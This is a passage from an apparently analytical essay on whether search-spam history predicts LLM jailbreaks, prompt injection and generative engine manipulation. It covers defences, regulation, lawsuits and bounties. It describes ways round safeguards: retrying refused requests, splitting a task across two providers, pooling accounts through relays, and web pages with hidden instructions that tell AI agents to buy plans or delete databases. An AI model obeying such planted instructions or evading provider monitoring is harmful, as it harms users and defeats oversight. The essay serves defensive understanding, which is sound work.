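| Nothing | Fixing software bugs | 61.2% | 0% | 97% and 0% |
| Content, but no changes to the plan | Office, travel and banking tasks | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% and 0% |
| Numbers and fixed choices | Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% and 0% |
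| Numbers and fixed choices | Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% and 0% |
| Numbers and fixed choices | Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% and 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | Fixing software bugs | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97% and 0% |
| Hints of up to 200 characters | Office, travel and banking tasks | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% and 0.1% |

The cost depends mostly on how much of the text the task requires. To schedule a meeting, an agent only needs to know which times suit the other person, and a fixed list can express that. A bug report may take several paragraphs to explain what went wrong, and much of that is lost when the reader can pass on only a category, a file and some line numbers. (The result for the fixed plan is slightly unfair, since Hu and colleagues allowed that system three attempts instead of the usual ten, which by their account lowered its score from about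 35 percent.)

Their own design, Twin Agent, avoids most of the loss. One agent reads everything and sends short hints to a second agent, which acts without seeing the untrusted text. Another filter checks each hint. The average understates some losses, because success on tasks in the messaging program Slack fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent while other tasks improved. In the bug-fixing tests, running two agents cost about twice as much as running one.

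Twin Agent is also less certain to stop an attack, because a hint is still text and can contain an instruction, which a number or a choice from a fixed list can't. Hu and colleagues assume that an attack short enough to fit in a hint will rarely fool a modern model. When they attacked the system with full knowledge of its design, they succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7 percent. None of the 11 succeeded again in five further runs each, so luck played a part, but an attacker who can try many times doesn't need every attempt to succeed.

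Numbers can still be false. In the shopping test, the reader scored each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and on how relevant it was, and the agent used the median of each score. A single hidden command therefore had no effect, but a seller who writes more than half the reviews controls the median. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't stop misinformation. The design can end indirect prompt injection for some tasks, but it can't end deceptive GEO, because a generative engine has to read claims to answer a question.

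Jailbreak text comes from the user, and a provider can't ignore its own users' requests, but it can refuse a whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would affect many legitimate users. Honest people lost out, as they did with the keywords tag, though Anthropic reduced the loss by sending the blocked queries to a less capable model.

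## Can rules, bans and lawsuits make manipulation unprofitable?

A generative engine can't recommend a bicycle without reading what people write about bicycles, and companies pay some of those people. No filter will keep out every paid claim, so platforms and governments also try to make these claims unprofitable, as they do with the sale of jailbroken models. In the search era, spammers replaced a seized web address within days but had much more trouble replacing a bank, so the effect of any penalty depends mainly on how easily the manipulator can recover from it.

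### What Google tolerates

Platforms seldom ban a whole trade. Google, for example, treats an advertorial with a paid link as an ordinary advertisement if the link carries the right tag, and as spam if it doesn't. This gives publishers a reason to comply, because it leaves them something they are allowed to sell.

This division is harder to make for AI answers. A placement can influence an answer through its text alone, without a link, and Google's policies offer no tag that would make a model discount a paid sentence. A publisher can label the article as an advertisement, but the model may omit the label when it summarises the text. Wen and colleagues therefore call for disclosure in the answer itself, along with outside audits of commercial influence. These measures would help where the engine's operator knows about a payment, but it doesn't know about most of them.

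A March 2025 copy of Google's policies defines spam as content designed to deceive users or to manipulate Google's systems in order to rank highly. Since May 2026 the definition has also included attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. The penalties have not changed, and a site that keeps evading the rules can also have more of its pages removed from search results or lose its place in features such as Top Stories.

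The new wording is broad, but Google still describes most of the specific practices it forbids in terms of rankings and links, and it gives no example of a manipulated AI answer. Mass-produced product lists probably break the rule against scaled content. A single competent article that praises a paying client and contains no link is much harder to classify. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* points out that the methods that get a brand into AI answers resemble the ones Google calls spam, and that nobody outside Google knows where the line is between earning a mention and engineering one. Google began a spam update in June, its second of the year, but hadn't said whether it would police AI answers with a dedicated update or with its usual automated system and manual reviews.

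Google's older rule against automated queries, including those that check rankings, might hurt GEO vendors more. They depend on such queries to learn which pages get cited, and would have to pay more for that information if Google blocked those queries. Blocking them would also hinder independent researchers, as happened to the team tracking pharmacy spam when Google limited automated searches.

### Thirteen words on somebody else's site

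A search penalty applies to the site that carries the spam. The links J.C. Penney bought pointed to its own pages, so Google had an obvious target. A seller who plants 13 words in a Reddit thread has no page of their own in the results, and Google is very unlikely to demote Reddit over one comment.

Google forbids spammy forum posts, though it notes that site owners are often unaware of them. But its site reputation policy, which targets content that takes advantage of a host site's reputation, exempts forums, comment sections, wire services and press release services. These exemptions make sense, since a forum exists to publish other people's writing, but they also cover the kinds of pages where a GEO vendor would most like to appear.

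Google could instead punish the company that the comment praises, but then anyone could get a rival punished by posting obviously fake praise for it. Punishing sites for bought links invited the same kind of sabotage. Discounting the comment is safer, but the seller can try again by posting another one.

Penalties also work better on some manipulators than on others. Google warns that after a spam update, a site that has fixed its violations may improve only once Google's automated systems have detected the change over a period of months. That delay deprives an established company of months of visitors to its website but doesn't affect a Bilibili account with nine followers. A company may not notice a penalty in AI answers, because, as Search Engine Journal notes, no dashboard shows whether an answer cited a site or passed it over. Nobody has published a measurement of how much manipulated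 material the 2026 policy has removed from Google's AI answers, or for how long.

### Search King's lost rank

Google's right to demote a business was in dispute two decades ago. Search King, an Oklahoma company, ran a network that arranged advertisements on other people's websites and priced them partly by each site's PageRank. In 2002 Google sharply lowered the PageRank it displayed for Search King's site and removed the advertising network's PageRank. Search King sued, claiming Google had deliberately damaged its business relationships.

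In May 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the case. The judge accepted that Google might have acted on purpose, but held that a PageRank is an opinion about a website's significance. Nobody can prove such an opinion false, so the US Constitution protected it as free speech, and Search King had no claim under Oklahoma law.

*Search King v. Google* is a single trial court's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. But it reduced the legal risk to Google of demoting sites in the United States, where a spammer who sues must first overcome the free speech argument. An AI company that stops citing a vendor's articles could presumably make the same argument, though a written answer that states a falsehood about a company is a different matter from a low rank. Google has less freedom in Europe, as its retreat over rented space on publishers' sites showed.

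### When an article is an advertisement

The law can reach people a search penalty can't, because it applies to the client and the vendor wherever they publish. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an endorsement as deceptive if the endorser doesn't disclose a connection to the seller that readers wouldn't expect. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and their sale. A court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

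The bicycle maker in the Chinese network had 1,185 placements, which might have cost about $8,300. If an American company did the same, and a court treated every article as a fake review, the maximum penalty would be over $59 million. A court is unlikely to go that far, and a ranked list may not count as a review. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that penalty would cost the company an expected $59,000, about seven times the price of the campaign. The rule could therefore deter companies with assets in the United States, if they think they might be caught.

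European Union law bans paying for editorial content without making the payment clear to consumers. Since 2022 it has also banned search results that hide a payment for a higher ranking. The second ban applies to whoever provides the results. It fits GEO badly because the vendor pays the publishing platform, or just opens an account there, and doesn't pay the AI company. The first ban fits better, but to use it an authority has to connect an article to a client when the article hides the payment.

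Similarly, Article 14 of China's Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements, and an enforcement guide from August 2024 applies this to online content that promotes goods without a label. Tang and colleagues point out that, by this standard, an unlabelled article promoting a paying client is covert advertising even if every word is true. The authority therefore doesn't have to decide whether the article is any good, which is a difficulty for Google.

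### Fifty thousand yuan

In the spring of 2026, soon after the television broadcast about the invented wristband, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. It was the second such campaign in two years. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that the regulator widened it to include AI data poisoning. Its examples of poisoning included malicious marketing through GEO.

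Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September 2 the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. These totals cover every kind of AI misuse, from faked disaster footage to videos that harm children. The Chinese text of the September bulletin describes seven groups of cases, none of which concerns GEO. The closest involves accounts that advertised software for running fake social media users.

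Tang and colleagues say that bulletin named malicious GEO marketing, but its published text doesn't mention it. The bulletin is therefore less likely to be the reason the bicycle campaign dropped its rankings that same week. As many network accounts are publishing as before the broadcast, so there's little sign so far that publicity or the campaign reduced the supply of placements.

Market regulators, a separate branch of government, have fined individual vendors. In June 2026, the authorities in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined the vendor Baifu Technology (百付科技) 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000. *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026) reports that inspectors found six plaques on its office wall with titles such as "most influential brand in China's GEO industry". The company had bought them itself for 2,400 yuan. Its website showed an invented AI search result that gave it a score of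 99.6, a market share of 49 percent and a renewal rate of 99 percent. The company had adapted these numbers from competitors' advertising and published them through media brokers to improve its standing in AI answers.

The site also listed 20 success stories, but the company had provided the service to only 27 clients and couldn't substantiate the results. Baifu apologised, said it had served more than a thousand customers since 2017, and maintained that the case concerned only its own publicity.

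A Shenzhen vendor was fined the same amount, 50,000 yuan, in a case reported in October. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) describes a system that the vendor used to probe AI models and work out what they tend to cite. The vendor then invented industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator punished the invented ratings as false publicity under the rules against unfair competition, not the Advertising Law.

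Fifty thousand yuan is roughly what one listed company pays for a quarter's influence over answers about its earnings. Spread over Baifu's 27 clients, it comes to about 1,850 yuan each. Vendors also have to consider how likely a fine is. In an invented example with 1,000 vendors and ten such fines a year, the average vendor would lose

expected loss = 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 yuan a year

which is the price of about ten articles. The bad publicity may cost more, since a firm that sells reputation doesn't want to be known for its plaques.

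Both vendors had invented facts, which made their cases easy. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, by the Nankai University competition-law scholars 陈兵 and 朱家熠 (2026), explains why. A regulator can punish an invented rating without showing that an AI system repeated it or that anyone believed it. Publishing true information many times isn't illegal in itself. The hard case lies between these two, when a company floods several platforms with statements that are individually defensible but misleading together.

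A regulator could also argue that a vendor has disrupted an AI service by technical means. 陈 and 朱 think this needs much stronger proof, because an engine that cites something false hasn't necessarily malfunctioned in the legal sense. One bad answer isn't enough, since answers vary between attempts. They suggest repeated tests over time, together with citation records and logs of what the vendor posted, and they want clients, vendors and platforms to keep such records. They also warn that copies on other sites can keep feeding the answers even after the vendor is fined and the original article is deleted.

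Regulators could get more from each case by going after agencies and pools of accounts instead of single articles, as Tang and colleagues recommend. They found that 116 accounts, nearly all on Baijiahao, made up 5.8 percent of the accounts they analysed but carried 27.5 percent of the placements. Platforms would still have to watch for replacements. On Bilibili, the researchers found 250 old accounts that had published nothing until 2024 or later, which suggests that vendors can obtain accounts that look established.

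China also has new voluntary standards for the trade. They cover vendors' contracts, pricing, manipulation and how to measure a brand's visibility in AI answers, according to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026). A standard way to measure visibility would mostly protect clients, who now pay for screenshots that prove very little. If it stopped vendors from charging for these screenshots, it could cut vendors' revenue more than the fines have.

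### Closing accounts and checking identities

A provider's simplest penalty for jailbreaking is to close the account. This inconveniences an ordinary subscriber and costs a reseller a few dollars, or nothing if the supplier guarantees replacements. Providers have therefore started to make accounts harder to obtain.

Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models through its developer interface. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. The invented seller from the discussion of stolen accounts took in 1,300 dollars a month and used 100 accounts a month at six dollars each, leaving a profit of 700 dollars. Over 90 days that seller would need 300 people's documents. If each cost 20 dollars, the seller would spend an extra 2,000 dollars a month and lose 1,300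 dollars a month.

An identity check doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the company that owns the key has already passed it. Such checks should therefore hinder sellers who register accounts in bulk but not those who steal keys, and they may push some bulk registrants towards theft. They also shut out honest developers who have no accepted document or don't want to hand one over.

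Users who verify their identity can also get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a scheme that gives verified security professionals wider use of its models for defensive work. The same approach could suit biologists, whose questions Anthropic blocked almost entirely when it launched Claude Fable 5.

Vetted access takes honest customers away from the jailbreak trade, since a penetration tester with permission has no need to trick the model. It could also make filters more accurate, because if most professionals who ask alarming questions moved to a separate channel, a larger share of the remaining flags would be real attacks. But a vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Comparing prices on underground forums before and after a provider introduced vetting would show whether it made accounts scarcer, but nobody seems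 to have done this.

### Microsoft goes to court

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of stealing API keys from customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, which lets companies use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and using them to run a business. The group supplied a program called de3u, which let people make images with OpenAI's DALL-E model without writing any code. A second program sent these people's requests to Microsoft's computers and made the requests appear to come from the customers whose keys the group had stolen.

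Unlike most sellers of stolen access, this group also added features that helped users get around Microsoft's content filters. Users made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and Microsoft cancelled the stolen keys and strengthened its safeguards. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group speculated online about who would be identified. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers to blame fellow members. In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

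Microsoft had discovered the activity in July 2024, so the service lasted at least five months, much longer than most jailbreaks do now. The seizure ended the site's income, but the wider trade in stolen access continued. Microsoft didn't publish what the group had earned or whether its customers went elsewhere. A person whose real name is in a court file can't change it as easily as a fake-handbag shop changed its web address, and the quarrels suggest that the members understood this.

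Lawsuits like this one are also slow and need a plaintiff with Microsoft's resources. They make the most sense against people who run the infrastructure for many users and very little sense against someone who shares a prompt on Discord.

### Paying for jailbreaks

Google invites people to report search spam but doesn't offer a bounty. AI companies pay for some reports, and the terms depend on who is harmed.

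| Programme | What qualified | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A universal jailbreak on questions about dangerous weapons | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, summer 2025 | The first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| Google, October 2025 | Security flaws in AI products, such as an injection that makes an assistant unlock somebody's door | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

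Google excluded ordinary jailbreaks from its programme and asked users to report them through the product. These jailbreaks, such as getting a chatbot to swear, mostly affect the user's own conversation.

The bounties compare well with what criminals earn. A $25,000 prize nearly matches the revenue of the criminal service WormGPT over about eight weeks. A seller with 200 customers at $13 a month would earn about $600 from a jailbreak that lasted a week. But the companies pay these sums only for rare and difficult finds, so the usual forum jailbreak earns no bounty, and its author may as well post or sell it.

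Most participants earn little. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration of its classifiers, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic paid four of them a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that all participants spent. A contest like this attracts people who enjoy the problem or want the reputation, much as SEO contests did. Some of them might otherwise have published what they found. Professional criminals have less reason to take part, because the stricter programmes vet applicants and require them to keep their findings secret.

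Rewards for reporting jailbreaks mainly shorten a jailbreak's lifetime, since the provider can train its detectors on a reported attack before anyone sells it. They can also make the next jailbreak harder to find, because the easy ones have been removed. No company has shown how large either effect is. A company could do so by recording how often reported jailbreaks were already in use by others, and for how long.

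Providers' terms generally forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who studies jailbreaks outside these programmes can lose an account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers and other supporters signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly.

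Companies cannot easily promise to protect researchers, because a researcher's prompts look exactly like an attacker's. If they protected anyone who claimed to be doing research, they would also protect criminals who made the same claim. Supporters of a safe harbour answer that universities or other independent bodies, rather than the providers, could vet researchers in advance, and that researchers could appeal if a provider closed their accounts.

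Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks. In October 2024 the Office declined to recommend one for AI research, partly because the obstacles researchers described, such as closed accounts, came from companies' terms rather than from that law. For now, the threat of a ban probably deters academics who use their real names more than criminals who use stolen keys.

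## Where does the comparison with search spam fail?

A spammer banned by Google loses an audience they can't replace, but someone banned by an AI provider for jailbreaking can download a model and carry on without a provider. Search spam and prompt manipulation differ in other ways too, and a difference that matters for jailbreaks may hardly matter for manipulated answers.

### A trick that many people can use at once

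Only one page can rank first for "Cialis", so a spammer who gives away a good trick creates rivals for the same place. Sellers also compete to appear in AI answers, which have room for only a few of them. But a jailbreak still works for its author, at least at first, even if a thousand strangers copy it, which helps explain why people shared so many in ChatGPT's first year.

But sharing a jailbreak gets it blocked sooner, because every use gives the provider another chance to notice it. Suppose a provider blocks a jailbreak after 10,000 uses. A criminal who uses it 100 times a day and tells nobody can keep it for 100 days. If 99 other people start using it at the same rate, it lasts one day, and the criminal gets 100 uses out of it instead of 10,000. Heavy users therefore have far more to lose from sharing a jailbreak than people who post one for fun or reputation.

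Heavy users therefore have a reason to hoard jailbreaks, as did some of the Discord users who asked others to keep them off public sites. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar pattern for attack scripts on cybercrime forums, where developers sell a script while it works well and people give it away once it doesn't. One forum member wrote that the few people who succeed with AI-generated influencer schemes avoid attention, while some of the others set themselves up as gurus.

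Public jailbreaks are therefore probably older and weaker than the ones people keep to themselves. Forum users complain that jailbreaks last only a few days, but that may be true only of the public ones. If fewer jailbreaks appear on forums next year, this could mean fewer exist or their owners have become more careful.

### One success in a thousand attempts

A searcher can skip a spam result and click on the next one, so a search engine can tolerate some spam. An AI provider has to be stricter about jailbreaks that produce instructions for a biological weapon.

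Suppose a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, so p = 0.001, and an attacker makes n = 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

If a spam filter misses one page in 1,000, a spammer who publishes 1,000 pages will get about one into the results, which is hardly worth the trouble. That failure rate is excellent for a spam filter but terrible for a safeguard against weapons, where an attacker may need to succeed only once. To cut the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts to 1 percent, the provider would need a safeguard that fails only about once in 100,000 attempts.

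The formula assumes that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than 63 percent. But the safeguard may fail more often on some requests than on others. Suppose it fails 1 percent of the time for one request in ten and never fails for the rest. The average failure rate is still one in 1,000, yet an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request 1,000 times has only a 10 percent chance of success.

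There is little direct evidence on repeated attempts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the hacking skills of open-weight models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the researchers got past these refusals by trying again a few times. Stronger safeguards hold up much better. The testers of Anthropic's newest filter found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have about a 0.5 percent chance of finding such a flaw, though a rate based on a single success is very rough.

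People who plant injections repeat themselves too. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement page that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The attempts used different disguises and several languages. Varying them helps because a filter that catches one copy of a sentence will catch 24 identical copies, but it may miss some of 24 different attempts.

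Most jailbreaks do no serious harm, and somebody with instructions for a weapon still needs materials and skill to build it, so the serious problem is limited to a few subjects. For those, providers should be willing to refuse many more honest requests than a search engine would, as Anthropic did when it blocked almost all biology questions. For milder subjects, they may settle for an imperfect filter, as search engines have. A forecast should treat the two groups separately, because the average jailbreak success rate across all subjects could fall while the most dangerous failures became more common.

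### The provider can see who is trying

Google could see spam pages, but it had to guess who had made them. An AI provider sees the account and every failed attempt. It also sees the whole conversation, which matters because some jailbreakers start with a harmless topic and gradually move to a forbidden one. Hughes and colleagues add that police could monitor criminals through their use of chatbots.

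This makes repeated attempts more expensive. Suppose the provider in the example above closes an account after 20 attempts. The chance of success with one account is then 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 percent, so an attacker needs 50 accounts on average to find one jailbreak. At six dollars per stolen account, that costs 300 dollars. An organised criminal group could easily afford this, but a seller who needed a new jailbreak every week would spend about 1,300 dollars a month, as much as the revenue of the seller with 100 customers in the earlier example.

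Attackers make their activity harder for providers to see by pooling accounts through relay services. A 2026 forum post recommended a jailbreak that uses two companies' models for the same task, so at least one company sees only part of it. Providers can look for the network traces that relay services leave. They also benefit when attackers are careless, as when Google Threat Intelligence Group noticed the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws.

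On balance, this difference favours the defender. Providers should be able to do better against jailbreaks than search engines did against spam, as long as accounts are hard to replace. The difference helps much less against manipulated answers, because the user is usually the victim and the manipulator has only published a web page. A provider may notice GEO vendors who ask the same shopping questions every day, but honest companies also ask such questions to check how assistants describe them.

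### Models that nobody can patch

A provider sees nothing when somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports on Luciferus, a service that Sophos found advertised on the hacking forum Exploit in August. The seller presents it as an alternative to jailbreaking and claims to have built its model, but Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

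The forum advertisement lists subscriptions from 35 to 75 dollars a month, while the service's website lists them from 22 to 47 dollars. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer. The model supplied code without objecting, though Sophos didn't run or verify it. People may buy such a service mainly for its stability. OpenAI can disable a ChatGPT jailbreak overnight, but Alibaba can't change a copy of Qwen that somebody else has downloaded.

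Customers don't necessarily need a seller either. In July, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, with labels indicating that they lack safeguards (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Criminals increasingly build paid services on such models, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025).

Spammers never had a substitute like this, because a private copy of Google would have no searchers. Jailbreakers need only a capable model, so open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for a jailbreak:

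highest price for jailbroken access = price of an unrestricted open model + value to the buyer of the closed model's extra ability

Prices have fallen, as one would expect if this limit matters. In 2023 several services charged 90 dollars a month or more. In 2026 the Kriminal service started at 12.99 dollars, and MessiahGPT costs eight dollars a month, according to *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Antipov, 2026). *'MessiahGPT' AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes how its sellers market it to criminals. But more competition or worse products could also explain the lower prices. And the limit works only if buyers know what they're getting, which the sellers in Kommersant's report concealed.

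Kriminal is also the best evidence that open models aren't a perfect substitute for closed ones. Its sellers pay to use Grok, a closed model, which would make little sense if they thought a free model was just as good. Forum users were dissatisfied with open models too, even though jailbreaks for those models never expire.

Researchers have measured how many months open models lag behind closed ones. *Open-weight models* collects estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests.

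| Source | What it measured | How far behind open models were |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public data | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private data | 8 to 10 months |

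The larger gap on private tests suggests that public tests may overstate open models' abilities, so six months is a reasonable rough estimate of the gap in hacking. A jailbreak of the best closed model therefore gives an attacker about that much of a lead over open models. The lead is almost useless for writing phishing emails, which older models already do well, but it could be very useful for finding unknown software flaws. UK AISI warns that its July result doesn't show whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. In a later joint test with its American counterpart, UK AISI found that the open model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American closed models.

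The closed models aren't cheaper to use. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. On tasks that both models could always solve, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Better safeguards on closed models should therefore delay misuse by months, after which some users can switch to open models. UK AISI argues that defenders can use this time to prepare. Open models also complicate Hughes and colleagues' suggestion to measure safeguards by the price of illicit services. That price could fall because a free alternative has improved, even if the safeguards haven't weakened.

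Manipulating answers differs from jailbreaking because a bicycle maker gains nothing by influencing a model on its own computer. It has to influence the assistants that shoppers use.

### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Search spammers had to publish a page and wait for Google to index it before they knew whether a trick worked. Someone attacking a model sees the result in seconds and can have another model write the next attempt. In the tests on GPT-3.5, software usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to make a disabled jailbreak work again.

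The clearest recent evidence of such speed comes from software security. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users, so they revealed the flaws before they protected anyone. Criminals had already planned to exploit a flaw that Google judged an AI model had helped them find.

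Defenders use the same abilities as attackers. Google's AI agent Big Sleep helped find a flaw that attackers were about to use, and Google stopped them in time. Google has also built CodeMender, an agent that repairs flaws. In December 2025 AISI found that AI companies' safeguards were improving, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in that article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

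That reply is persuasive for hospitals, which have to install each update themselves. A chatbot provider can update its model for every user at once, just as Google can change its ranking for every searcher. Automation should therefore speed up both jailbreakers and defenders without giving jailbreakers the advantage that attackers have over hospitals. By early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no breakthrough against the core safeguards of the leading models. Attackers were targeting the software around the models, including LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to models.

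Weekly retraining worked well on the jailbreaks of 2023, but it may be too slow if attackers can produce a new batch every hour. Faster writing probably matters less for manipulated answers, because clients with more placements didn't appear in more answers, and search spammers who used language models to publish more pages were competing with others doing the same.

### When the assistant does the buying

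A spam result can mislead a searcher, but the searcher still decides whether to buy. At the fake Chanel shop, about one visit in 151 led to an order. An AI agent allowed to spend money could make that decision without its user. A hidden instruction would match the shop's order rate if it got about 0.7 percent of visiting agents to buy something.

Website owners are already trying to manipulate AI systems. Unit 42 found a page with instructions for an AI system to sign its user up for a paid plan, and others with instructions to delete a database or reveal a company's contact data. The pages don't show whether the instructions worked, and Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an injection had fooled an advertisement checker in actual use. But the possible gains are growing, since UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes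 tasks such as transferring assets.

Some lessons from search spam still apply. A fraudulent shop needs a bank to take payment from an agent, just as it does from a person, and card companies can cut off that bank. The designs that stop untrusted text from triggering actions would also help. But banks and card companies can't help when an agent deletes a database, because nobody has to collect any money.

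It's less clear that an assistant that only writes answers is more dangerous than a list of links. People open fewer pages when Google shows an AI summary, but this doesn't prove they compared the links carefully before. An assistant can also read more pages than most shoppers would, and Google's AI Overviews recognised the bicycle maker's royal title as commercial promotion.

If agents start to do much of people's shopping, the mix of manipulators should change. Most GEO clients today sell ordinary goods and want to persuade people. Agents that pay without asking the user would attract fraudsters, who could profit even at a much lower success rate because each success would be worth more.

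### Which differences matter most

The ranking below is a judgement about how much each difference weakens the comparison with search spam, from most to least.

| Rank | Manipulated answers | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single answers and actions: an agent can do harm before its user has checked anything | Open-weight models: users can leave the provider altogether |
| 2 | Severe harm: one bad action can matter more than many bad recommendations | Severe harm: one success on a dangerous subject may be too many |
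| 3 | Automation: text is cheaper, but trusted places to publish it are not | Visible accounts: the provider can count attempts, unless attackers pool accounts |
| 4 | Visible accounts: the provider mostly sees the victim | Automation: both sides get faster |
| 5 | Copying: places in an answer are scarce, as they are in search results | Copying: sharing is free at first but shortens a jailbreak's life |
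| 6 | Open-weight models: manipulators need the assistants that people use | Single answers and actions: the user wants the output anyway |

The two differences at the top matter for manipulated answers mainly when agents take actions. The comparison is therefore strong for shopping recommendations and much weaker for agents with access to money or files. It is generally weaker for jailbreaks, because the history of search has no equivalent to a free copy of the search engine that comes with its own audience.

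How well the history of search spam predicts jailbreaks depends on the gap between open and closed models. If companies stopped releasing their best models openly and the gap grew to several years, people who wanted the newest abilities would depend on a few providers, much as spammers depended on Google. That history would then be a better guide to jailbreaks than it is now.
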